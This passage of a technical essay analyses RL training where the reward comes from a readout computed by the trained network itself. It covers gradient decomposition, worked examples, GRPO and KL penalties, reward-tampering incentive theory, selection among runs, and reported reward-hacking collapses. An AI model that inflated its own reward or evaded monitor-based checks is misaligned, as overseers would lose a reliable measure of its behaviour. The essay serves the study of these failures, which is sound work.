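The part η‖b‖² is the update's intended improvement, and it is never negative. The part η(b·c) is the effect of drift. It is positive if the weight changes that favour highly scored answers also raise the scores, negative if they lower them, and zero if the answers and the scores depend on separate weights. When b·c is less than −‖b‖², the average live score falls even though the update made the highly scored answers more likely.

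Korbak and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which the two parts of the gradient cancel exactly. In distributional policy gradients, developers assign each text a number P(y) that says how common it should be relative to other texts. The reward is P(y)/π_θ(y), so it is higher for texts that the model produces too rarely, and it falls as the model learns to produce them. The average reward is the sum of all the P(y), whatever the model does, so the full gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore uses only the behaviour term, which moves the model towards the intended mix of texts. Here a reward that changes with the weights is useful, and training succeeds although the average reward never rises.

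### A worked example with one weight

A made-up network with a single weight s shows how much the results of the three rules can differ. The network gives either a good output A or a bad output B. The chance of A is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises from 0 to 1 as s increases. The readout scores A at 0.6 whatever the weight, and scores B at 0.4 + 0.5s. Training starts at s = 0, where the two outputs are equally likely, the readout ranks them correctly, and J = 0.50.

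Writing σ for σ(s), the average score and its two gradient terms are

J(s) = 0.6σ + (0.4 + 0.5s)(1 − σ)

behaviour term = σ(1 − σ)(0.2 − 0.5s)

readout term = 0.5(1 − σ).

If training takes small steps and sampling noise is ignored, the three rules lead to these results:

| Rule | Final s | Chance of A | Score of B | Average score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen readout | keeps rising | tends to 100% | 0.40 | tends to 0.60 |
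| Behaviour term alone | 0.4 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full gradient | about 1.6 | 83% | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The frozen readout always scores B at 0.4, so A keeps its lead of 0.2 and the optimizer keeps making A more likely.

When training uses only the behaviour term, each step towards A also raises B's score. At s = 0.4 the two outputs score the same, the behaviour term is zero, and training stalls with B still appearing 40 per cent of the time. The average score is 0.60, the same as in the frozen run, so a developer who watched only the average could not tell a model that almost always gives A from one that gives A 60 per cent of the time. J would be higher at a larger s, so training has not stalled at a maximum. Research on performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data it faces, draws the same distinction between stable points and optima.

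The full gradient keeps raising s past 0.4, because its readout term is still positive there. Training settles where the readout and behaviour terms cancel. By then B scores twice as much as A, so the behaviour term pushes towards B, while the readout term pushes s higher to raise B's score. The chance of A ends at 83 per cent only because the weight that inflates B's score also happens to make A more likely. The readout from the start of training would give this policy a reward of about 0.57, so most of the rise in reward from 0.50 to 0.70 comes from drift in the readout.

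If 0.5 is changed to −0.5, B scores 0.4 − 0.5s. With the behaviour term alone, each step towards A then lowers B's score and widens A's lead. The chance of A tends to 100 per cent, and the drift now speeds up learning: the chance reaches 90 per cent in about 30 per cent of the steps it takes with the frozen readout.

Here the average live score misleads in the other direction, because a developer who saw it fall might stop a run that was working. At s = 0 the behaviour term is 0.05 and the readout term is −0.25, so their inner product is −0.0125, which outweighs the intended gain of 0.0025. J falls from 0.50 to about 0.41, by which time the chance of A has reached 73 per cent, and then climbs towards 0.60.

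The full gradient does badly in this version because lowering s, which inflates B's score, raises J faster than favouring A does. So s falls without limit, J rises without limit, and the model ends up giving only B. In the first version, the full gradient produced more good outputs than the behaviour term alone, so neither rule is better in general.

The example shows only what can happen. A real readout often has a maximum score, which would stop the runaway, and a real network has so many weights that the sign of b·c is hard to predict without measuring it.

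### Training runs with one term or both

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the full gradient. The model first writes out its reasoning about a question, and the same network then has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The reward is the log-probability it gives to the correct answer, minus the corresponding figure for the untrained model. Viteri and colleagues point out that standard methods would treat this reward as independent of the weights. They include both the usual policy-gradient term and the gradient of the reward itself, with equal weight.

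They also trained a version without the readout term. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 66.6 per cent with the full gradient and 62.0 per cent without the term. The gain was largest on sums of fifteen numbers, where accuracy was 98 per cent instead of 81. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full gradient did worse, with 57.1 per cent against 62.2.

The readout term seems to do little harm in this case because the correct answers come from a dataset. The network can raise the score of a given piece of reasoning only by giving the correct answer a higher probability, which is what the developers want it to learn. When the reward is a truth probe's score, no dataset supplies the correct answer, so training could raise the score of a wrong year for a battle. Viteri and colleagues also tested the reasoning on three other models that the training had not changed. As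 training went on, the reasoning helped these models predict the correct answers too, so the rise in reward was not only a change in how the trained network scored its own text.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewards a model for its "self-certainty" rather than for correct answers. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions for each next token (a word or piece of a word) are from giving every token the same probability. Their method, Intuitor, puts this live score into GRPO as a plain number, so it uses only the behaviour term. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 67.3 to 79.2 per cent, close to the 82.6 per cent that GRPO reached with the correct answers.

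Zhao and colleagues then tried maximizing self-certainty directly, using its negative as the loss. Self-certainty rose quickly and accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the model becomes more certain without getting better at the task. In the two-term formula, differentiating the score of text the model has already produced gives the readout term without the behaviour term. One would expect the collapse if the optimizer could make the model confident more easily than it could make it correct.

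This comparison suggests that the readout term is the more dangerous of the two when nothing outside the network anchors the score, but it doesn't show that the behaviour term alone is safe. When Zhao and colleagues moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed under their original settings, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per question. Other confidence scores also failed under GRPO. Rewarding low entropy left a smaller model producing the same character whatever the prompt, and rewarding the log-probability of the whole answer led to ever shorter answers. These failures could come from drift or from the policy finding answers that the score had overrated from the start, and the experiments don't separate the two.

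### What subtracting the group mean cancels

GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so the differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. If drift adds 0.2 to every score, the mean rises to 0.8 but the differences stay the same, so the inflation doesn't change the behaviour term.

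On average, this would be true even without the subtraction. Adding a constant k to every score adds k · E[∇log π_θ(y)] to the behaviour term, and that expectation is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. Mohamed and colleagues express the same fact by writing the behaviour term as the covariance between the score and ∇log π_θ(y), which adding a constant to the score cannot change. In a finite sample, however, a large constant adds a lot of noise, and subtracting a baseline removes it. *iGRPO* (2026) notes that any baseline leaves the expected gradient correct if it does not depend on the sampled tokens. GRPO's mean depends on them slightly because it includes the answer's own score. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only makes the expected update a little smaller.

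Because GRPO subtracts a separate mean for each question, it also cancels drift that affects some questions more than others. If the probe comes to overrate every answer about battles by the same amount, training doesn't favor any of those answers over the others more than it did before.

Subtracting the mean does not help when drift changes the ranking. Suppose drift adds 0.5 to the first of the four answers and nothing to the rest. The scores are now 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.725. The first answer was 0.3 below the mean and is now 0.075 above it, so the next update makes it more likely. GRPO would make the same update if the first answer deserved the higher score.

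In the worked example, B's score rises while A's stays the same, so GRPO would still stop near s = 0.4. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, in a group with two A's and two B's, each A gets an advantage of +1 and each B gets −1, whether A leads by 0.2 or by 0.01. The updates therefore stay strong as the scores converge and reverse once B is ahead, so s would hover around 0.4. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which would shrink the updates when the scores are very close.

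With the full gradient, subtracting the mean may not cancel a uniform rise in scores. The scores' differences from their group mean add up to zero, so if derivatives pass through the mean as well as the individual scores, the group's readout terms cancel. Viteri and colleagues treat the mean and standard deviation as constants when they take derivatives, so the readout term survives and the optimizer can increase the objective by raising every score in the group together. This was harmless for a reward based on known answers, but with a truth probe the optimizer would directly inflate the scores.

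### What a KL penalty constrains

Developers often add a penalty to keep the model's behaviour close to that of a reference model, usually the one they started with. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))],

where y is drawn from π_θ. The training objective becomes J(θ) − β · KL, and a larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

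The weights being trained also compute the penalty, so its gradient also has two terms. Korbak and colleagues show that the one corresponding to the readout term is zero on average, for the same reason that a constant drops out of the behaviour term. Developers can therefore subtract the penalty from the reward and treat the result as a plain number without changing the penalty's average gradient.

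The opposite shortcut is to put a KL estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this gives only the part of the gradient that corresponds to the readout term. For the simplest estimate, the log-ratio itself, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that this gradient averages to zero when the answers come from the current model, so the penalty has no effect on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds this practice in several open-source releases and concludes that it usually fails to enforce the intended penalty. Half the square of the log-ratio, however, does give the right gradient when the answers come from the current model.

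Korbak and colleagues prove that when the penalty works and the reward is fixed, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The penalty therefore limits how far a given difference in score can shift behaviour. With a live readout, the scores keep changing, so the best policy changes too.

A penalty with β = 0.1, using the starting policy as the reference, changes where training stops in the first version of the worked example. With a frozen readout, training now stops at s = 2, where the chance of A is 88 per cent. With the behaviour term alone, it stops at s = 0.33, where the chance of A is 58 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without the penalty. B's score still rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The penalty slightly reduces the drift because s moves less, but it does not repair the readout.

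The KL penalty limits the drift only because one weight controls both the outputs and the scores. If the network has a second weight, u, that adds to B's score without affecting the outputs, B scores 0.4 + 0.5s + u. Changing u then has no effect on the KL divergence, and the behaviour term alone would leave u unchanged. But the readout term for u equals the chance of B, which is always positive, so the full gradient keeps raising u. Once B scores far more than A, the behaviour term also shifts the policy to B. The penalty cannot prevent this, because it is only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, for a policy that always gives B.

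Real networks may have similar freedom. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it considers, that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) constructs an example in which two models represent their inputs identically and the KL divergence between their outputs is about 0.002 in either direction, yet their representations of the possible outputs differ by more than a linear transformation.

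The 2025 paper also defines a stricter distance between output distributions and proves that models close by this measure do have similar representations, up to certain invertible linear transformations. This result might not protect a probe, because training could rotate the activations while the probe's direction w stayed fixed.

These results compare pairs of possible models. They don't show how far fine-tuning moves a single network from its starting point, and the measurements by Nabi and others described earlier suggest that the distance varies widely.

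A readout that uses only the output probabilities, such as self-certainty, would give a given answer the same score if the penalty kept those probabilities exactly the same. But very small changes in probability can raise self-certainty a lot, because it gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including those the model almost never uses. Suppose 100,000 unlikely tokens each have a probability of one in 100 million, and training makes each of them a thousand times less likely. The KL divergence at that step is about 0.001, but self-certainty rises by nearly 7 because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

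The penalty can still affect behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with four values of β, from 0 to 0.01. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 79 and 81 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark far from the training data, accuracy was 8.1 per cent without the penalty and 15.3 per cent with β = 0.005.

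## The view that the tampering results carry over

The formal results on reward tampering concern an agent that chooses actions, but the test behind them assumes little about the agent. Everitt and colleagues look for a directed path from a decision to a reward that passes through the reward function. An optimizer that sets the weights of a network with a live readout has such a path, and on this view that is enough for at least some of the results to apply to it.

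### The weights as the decision

To redraw the gridworld diagram for one training update, treat the optimizer as the decision-maker and the new weights as its decision.

| Gridworld | Training with a live readout |
|---|---|
| Agent | Optimizer |
| Action A₁ | New weights θ |
| Next state S₂ | Answers written with θ |
| Reward function Θ₂ | Readout computed with θ |
| Observed reward R₂ | Average live score J(θ) |

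The developers want changes in the weights to raise the score by changing the answers (weights → answers → score). The tampering path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ becomes weights → readout → score, and it exists because the weights being trained also compute the readout. Freezing the readout removes this path, so no optimizer, however powerful, could use it.

The optimizer also meets Everitt and colleagues' two conditions for an instrumental goal. It can cause an event, such as an answer with the wrong year for a battle scoring 0.7 instead of 0.4, and that event raises the average live score. Neither condition requires a plan or a belief. Everitt and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and gradient descent is a clear example. It has no model of the probe, the developers or the task, but it calculates how every weight affects the score.

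The calculus can also show that the path carries an influence, which the diagram can't. The readout term is the derivative of the score along the path weights → readout → score. If it is not zero, some small change to the weights would raise the score of the answers already given, and developers can calculate that change for any batch. The exception to Claim 1, for rewards already at their maximum, also has a counterpart, since the readout term is zero if every answer already has the maximum score.

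In the gridworld, the agent can step on a parameter tile without moving a rock, whereas each weight update may change the answers and the readout together. The optimizer also takes small steps, so it may never reach the weights with the highest score. These differences make the outcome harder to predict, but they don't rule out tampering.

### Which claims survive

Claim 1, that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, carries over when training uses the full gradient. In the one-weight example, most of the rise in the live score came from drift. The claim still needs the word "may", because when Viteri and colleagues trained with both terms, they tied the score to known correct answers, and the second path mostly led to weights the developers wanted.

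Claim 2 does not carry over to a single gradient step. A TI-considering agent may want to preserve its reward function because the results of its later decisions count in its present objective. The optimizer estimates only how the score would change with the weights at this update, without including the effects of later updates.

Suppose the developers intend to refit the truth probe on Friday. A TI-considering agent that expected this might try to prevent it. But Thursday's gradient step is the same whether or not the developers intend to refit the probe. Some optimizers use momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to the current one, but this brings in information only about the past.

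Claim 8 also fails to carry over, because the agent's reason to preserve its predictive model again depends on a later action, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ᴾᴹ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃.

It is only partly reassuring that these two claims don't carry over, because a gradient step won't block a correction but also won't preserve the readout. An agent of the kind in Claim 8 would have a reason to keep its representations in a form its reward function can interpret, which is roughly what developers using a live readout want.

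### Stable points and optima

When training uses the behaviour term alone, each update still changes the readout, but the optimizer leaves that effect out of its calculation. This resembles current-RF optimization, since the present readout scores every change in behaviour under consideration. To see where such training ends up, it helps to separate the two jobs that the weights do. Let

F(θ′, θ) = E[r_θ(y)], with y drawn from π_θ′,

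so that the weights θ′ write the answers and the weights θ score them. The full gradient climbs F(θ, θ), changing both arguments together. The behaviour term is the gradient with respect to θ′ alone, evaluated at θ′ = θ. Training with it stops at a point where no small change in the answers would raise the score, as long as the readout stays as it is.

*Partial Agency* describes a similar arrangement in game theory. A player's strategy affects its payoff directly, and also indirectly, because the other players know the strategy and respond to it. At a Nash equilibrium, each player maximizes its payoff through the direct effect and ignores the indirect one. Finding an equilibrium therefore requires solving for a fixed point instead of a maximum.

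*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes stability from optimality for models whose predictions change the data they face. In one of its examples, a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that model's own use would produce. A bank that keeps retraining on its latest data is looking for a stable model.

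Their simplest case is a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the forecast is ½ + θx, and the true chance of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ = ε = 0.2 and x = +1, the forecast at the stable point is 75 per cent, and the coin comes up heads 75 per cent of the time. At the optimum, the forecast is about 83 per cent, but the coin comes up heads about 77 per cent of the time. Although the forecast no longer matches the probability of heads, the expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because a more extreme forecast makes the coin easier to predict.

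Training on the behaviour term has the same mathematical structure as the method of Perdomo and colleagues, but with the roles reversed. They hold the data fixed while improving the predictions, whereas training on the behaviour term holds the scoring fixed while improving the answers. Both methods leave out one effect of the weights and move toward a fixed point that need not be a maximum.

The distance between a stable point and an optimum depends on the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, every stable point is close to every optimum. Without the conditions for convergence, retraining may never converge. Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex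 losses, so developers can't count on either result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable points can be far from optimal, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

Miller and colleagues treat this gap as a reason to directly minimize the performative risk, which is the error on the data a model itself produces. With a live readout, the case for seeking the optimum is much weaker. The weights with the highest live score may score highest because their readout is inflated, so a process that stops short of the optimum may be safer than one that reaches it.

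### Selection among training runs

Developers usually train a model several times with different settings, save copies of the weights along the way (checkpoints), and keep the one that does best. If they judge each run by its own live score, they are searching for the weights with the highest live score, even when every update within the runs uses only the behaviour term. This reopens the path weights → readout → score, because weights that inflate the readout can be selected for their higher score.

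A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the average scores of 20 runs differ because of real differences in answer quality, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and independent readout drift, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04. If both follow a normal distribution, the total has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best of the 20 runs will on average score about 0.093 above the mean. About 0.034 of that comes from better answers and 0.060 from drift. Training doesn't inflate the readout on average in this example, so the inflation in the chosen run comes from selecting the highest score.

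GRPO subtracts the group mean, which stops a uniform rise in scores from affecting the updates within a run. But a comparison between runs by average live score still includes the full rise.

Selection can also bring back something like Claim 2 if the developers compare runs using a copy of the readout saved at the start. A run then does well if its live readout has kept steering the policy towards answers that the saved copy rates highly. This favours runs that preserve the useful part of the original readout, although no single update is calculated to preserve it.

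Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer process can have this kind of effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's behaviour causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. It is "pursued" if the learner engages in the behaviour. In these terms, the path criterion shows where an incentive could be present, and the learning algorithm determines whether it is hidden.

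The first test is a prediction problem with two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number removes all variation in the first number at the next step, so a slightly worse guess now makes the next prediction easier.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so training should consider only the current round. An agent passes if it defects.

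Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. They did not change the loss or the rewards. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and they failed more often when replacements were more frequent.

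One explanation is that the outer process optimizes over a longer period than the learners inside it. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer process, maximizing total reward over several rounds, agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the outer process covered more than one round. Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it compared agents after every round. For this case, the researchers suggest correlation as a second mechanism. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward when agents are compared.

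Correlation alone can lead agents to cooperate, without any outer process. The researchers ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last move, its experience consists mainly of cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, which makes cooperation look better than it is in any given round. The failures to learn defection persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, the agents always learned to defect unless they started with one invented memory of mutual defection and a first round that followed cooperation.

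The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and they became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. The researchers compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Selection made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster, and the interests changed more overall. At accuracies below 60 per cent, selection caused less change than ordinary training, so only the stronger learners seem to have exploited their effect on readers.

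Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its action goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced failures in the first two tests to nearly the ordinary level, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with a population of ten and an interval of one step. No Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. In the recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning worse. The researchers think it is unsuitable when the copies of the environment diverge and require different behaviour.

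These experiments support the general claim that selection can reveal an incentive that the inner training rule hides, but they are small, and the rewards came from outside the learners. A live readout would probably make the problem worse in one way, because an inflated readout is in the weights and population-based training would copy it along with the policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, copying a successful agent does not copy its advantage, because the previous move is part of the environment.

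For the same reason, moving a network to a different set of questions would not remove its advantage. Having another run's network score its answers would be closer to context swapping. A network that inflated its own readout would then raise the scores of competing runs. This might not work if all the runs drifted in the same direction.

### Whether reward can select against wireheading

Some alignment researchers make a broader argument that treats training as a way of ruling out bad models. They compare two equally capable models, one that acts on an accurate account of how rewards are assigned and one that acts on an account of the intended task. The models do equally well except where the two accounts differ, for example because the grader makes a mistake, and there the first model predicts the reward better. They conclude that the rewards can never favor the second model over the first,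 even if the first wireheads.

Others reply that this overlooks the order in which a model's values form. Suppose a model comes to value collecting diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns how rewards are produced, collecting diamonds may already earn them, in which case the gradient would do little to strengthen a separate motive to seek reward. On this account, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processing led to a rewarded action, whether or not that processing represents where the reward comes from.

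In answer to that reply, the order of training examples may matter less than it seems. If a network behaves almost linearly over the range in which training moves its weights, a given example has much the same effect whenever it arrives. But the linear picture can't fully describe training, because a model that valued diamonds and then set its own learning rate to zero would receive no further correction. The disagreement seems to be partly empirical, and the answer may differ between language-model training and other reinforcement learning.

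With a live readout and the full gradient, good early values offer less protection than the reply implies. They may keep the policy from searching for ways to tamper, but the readout term does not depend on what the policy searches for. It can be nonzero from the first update, when the model has no information about its training. The first argument also becomes simpler, because it no longer requires comparing the motives of two models. If an inflated readout supplies the only score, that score cannot penalize the inflation.

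### Whether an optimizer counts as an agent

The redrawn diagram treats the optimizer as a decision-maker. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check whether that is justified. By its definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If the researchers moved the cheese to the left and gave the mouse time to learn, it would go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

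By this test, the training process is a better candidate for an agent than the trained policy. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement-learning process as an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. A learned policy is generally not an agent, because it does not adapt after training. They treat a thermostat the same way. If a heater began to cool the room, the existing thermostat would not adjust, but its designers would have built a different one had they known.

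The definition also gives a way to test whether a system is trying to influence a variable, which is to check whether it adapts to changes in how it can affect that variable. Developers could change how the weights affect the readout, train again, and see whether the final weights differ. With the full gradient, the final weights generally would differ, and each run would move towards weights that raise the live score under the new arrangement.

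The result is less clear for the behaviour term alone. In the worked example, reversing the weight's effect on the bad output's score raised the final chance of a good output from 60 to nearly 100 per cent, so the training process did adapt. But in the first version it stopped even though a larger weight would have given a higher live score. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if every agent maximizes its expected utility. A process that stops early in this way doesn't meet that condition, at least if its utility is the live score. Even training on the full gradient meets it only approximately, since it may stop at a local maximum.

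Kenton and colleagues also give a reason to distrust incentive diagrams. They discuss a proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. The diagram shows no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers trained the click predictor on past users' behaviour, the predictor already reflects how people respond to recommendations, and the recommender's policy will depend on that response. The same diagram fits both the safe and the unsafe version. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules connecting the variables, other than agents' decision rules, do not depend on other rules in the system.

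A diagram with the model's answer as the decision fails this condition when the readout is live, because the rule that produces the answer and the rule that scores it both depend on the weights. Making the weights the decision largely removes this problem. The readout is then an ordinary variable that the weights affect, and the network's architecture and the probe's w and b stay fixed.

The conclusion can also depend on which part of the system is treated as the decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues examine an actor-critic system, in which the critic tries to predict the reward and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Paul Christiano had pointed out to them that a diagram with the critic as the only agent shows no incentive to influence the reward, although the system as a whole clearly does influence it. They argue that the correct diagram has two agents, and that a coarser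 one treating the whole system as a single agent also shows the incentive. The same mistake is possible with a live readout. The policy can't alter the readout while the model is answering, so a diagram of the policy alone shows no tampering path, but a diagram that includes the training process does.

What counts as a decision therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The weights are fixed while the system produces a single answer, but they are what the process selects over a training run.

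## The view that the drift is a side effect and not tampering

When developers train on the behaviour term alone, which is the default in PPO and GRPO, the update does not directly push the readout up. The readout still moves because it shares weights with the policy, and on this view that movement is a side effect of training.

### Updates that ignore how the readout responds

Two versions of the one-weight example provide a simple test. The bad output B scores 0.4 + 0.5s in the first version and 0.4 − 0.5s in the second, so the two versions give identical scores at s = 0. The behaviour term is 0.05 in both, so a first update using only this term is the same, although it raises B's score in the first version and lowers it in the second. The full gradient is 0.30 in the first version and −0.20 in the second, so it moves the weight in opposite directions and inflates B's score in both.

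Drift can therefore be called "sought" if a readout that gave the same current scores but responded differently to changes in the weights would produce a different update. The full gradient produces sought drift, but a single update on the behaviour term produces only unsought drift. Over a whole run, however, the readout's response to the weights affects where training ends, because each update uses scores that earlier updates have altered. Developers who choose among runs by live score can also select for inflation.

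Some drift would probably occur even if the scores carried no information. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which the randomness of gradient descent made representations wander like a diffusing particle. The typical distance then grows with the square root of the number of updates, so a run four times as long drifts about twice as far.

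### Reward as something that shapes a policy

The side-effect view is supported by the account described earlier, in which reward strengthens whatever processing led to it and a trained policy need not aim at reward. For example, a person might train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it does. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since pressing it would mainly make the robot more inclined to press it again.

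One objection to this view is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Its defenders answer that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal of a maze is the only red object in it, training a robot to reach the goal also trains it to reach red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for reproductive success, but they mostly care about other things.

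Critics reply that a lower loss is a mechanistic reason to expect gradient descent to favour one model over another, and that a reward-seeking policy would have the lower loss wherever doing the task well doesn't earn the most reward. That policy doesn't have to be present at the start of training. Language models, for example, learned to handle the meaning of words even though they presumably began with crude statistics about which words occur together.

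The defenders respond that a lower loss explains why a result would score well, but not how training would produce it. They also say that the comparison with language models is misleading, because predicting text gives exact gradients towards the right output, whereas reinforcement learning updates only on what the policy has tried. They have since conceded that thoughts about reward may already be present for training to strengthen, because a language model is trained on text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins.

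This dispute is about the motives of policies, but the defenders' distinction between exact gradients and trial and error closely matches the two terms of the reward gradient. The readout term is an exact gradient towards higher scores. The critics are therefore right about the readout when training uses the full gradient, because inflating the readout lowers the loss and the optimizer can calculate how to inflate it. Their reply is weaker when training uses only the behaviour term, because inflating all scores equally does not change the expected update.

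The defenders' account also raises a difficulty for the side-effect view. If reward strengthens the processing that led to a well-scored answer, then with a live readout it may strengthen the same activations that the readout scores. Suppose the network is more likely to give a date confidently when its activations lie far along the probe's direction w. An update that favours confident dates could then push the activations further along w, which would raise the score of every confident date, including the wrong ones, and make b·c positive in the earlier notation. This drift would be unintended, but it would still be biased in the same direction at every step. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a probe's score shifted systematically under ordinary GRPO even when it was used only as a plain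 penalty, which they say contradicts earlier work.

### The resemblance to a TI-ignoring agent

The side-effect view has a formal counterpart in the TI-ignoring agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. The agent evaluates all its options with its present reward function. Similarly, an update on the behaviour term uses the present readout to evaluate changes in the answers. Neither calculation includes how the present choice affects the next reward function, or how that reward function affects later choices. After the reward function changes, both use the new one.

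The resemblance is imperfect because the agent compares every possible policy, whereas the update takes one small step from the current weights. It also holds only if the weights stay fixed while the policy collects its rewards. If the optimizer updated the network halfway through a long episode, the later rewards would come from the changed readout. Including them in the total would credit the earlier actions with any inflation they had caused, and training could reinforce those actions. Language-model training usually avoids this by finishing a batch of answers before changing the weights.

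Applied to training, Claim 3 would mean that an optimizer using only the behaviour term has no instrumental goal to influence the readout if the readout is private and state-based. This is the best formal support for calling the drift a side effect, but it protects developers less than it seems to, even if they accept the analogy.

### A missing goal does not keep the readout still

Claim 3 rules out a reason for changing the reward function, but it doesn't imply that the function will stay the same. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

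Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) examine this gap in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. Their method trains an agent to ignore any benefit that reaches it through the delicate part. They count current-RF optimization as a case of this method because it judges the future by a fixed copy of the reward function. But removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions taken without that incentive are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

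In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues then give each action a 10 per cent chance of being random. If the second agent pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path, because the way is now clear. Drift is similar under training on the behaviour term. Once the wrong year's score has risen, the next update makes that year more likely, even though no update is designed to raise the score.

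Their second experiment uses the news-recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with readers' preferences as the delicate part. When selecting among recommenders, they scored each one as if its recommendations had not affected readers' preferences. Over 100 repetitions, this slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see.

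Farquhar and colleagues say that an example can show that a system is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function. That assumption is plausible for a program on a separate computer, but a live readout is not isolated in this way. In the one-weight example, the behaviour term alone raises B's score from 0.40 to 0.60.

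### What shared weights do to the assumptions

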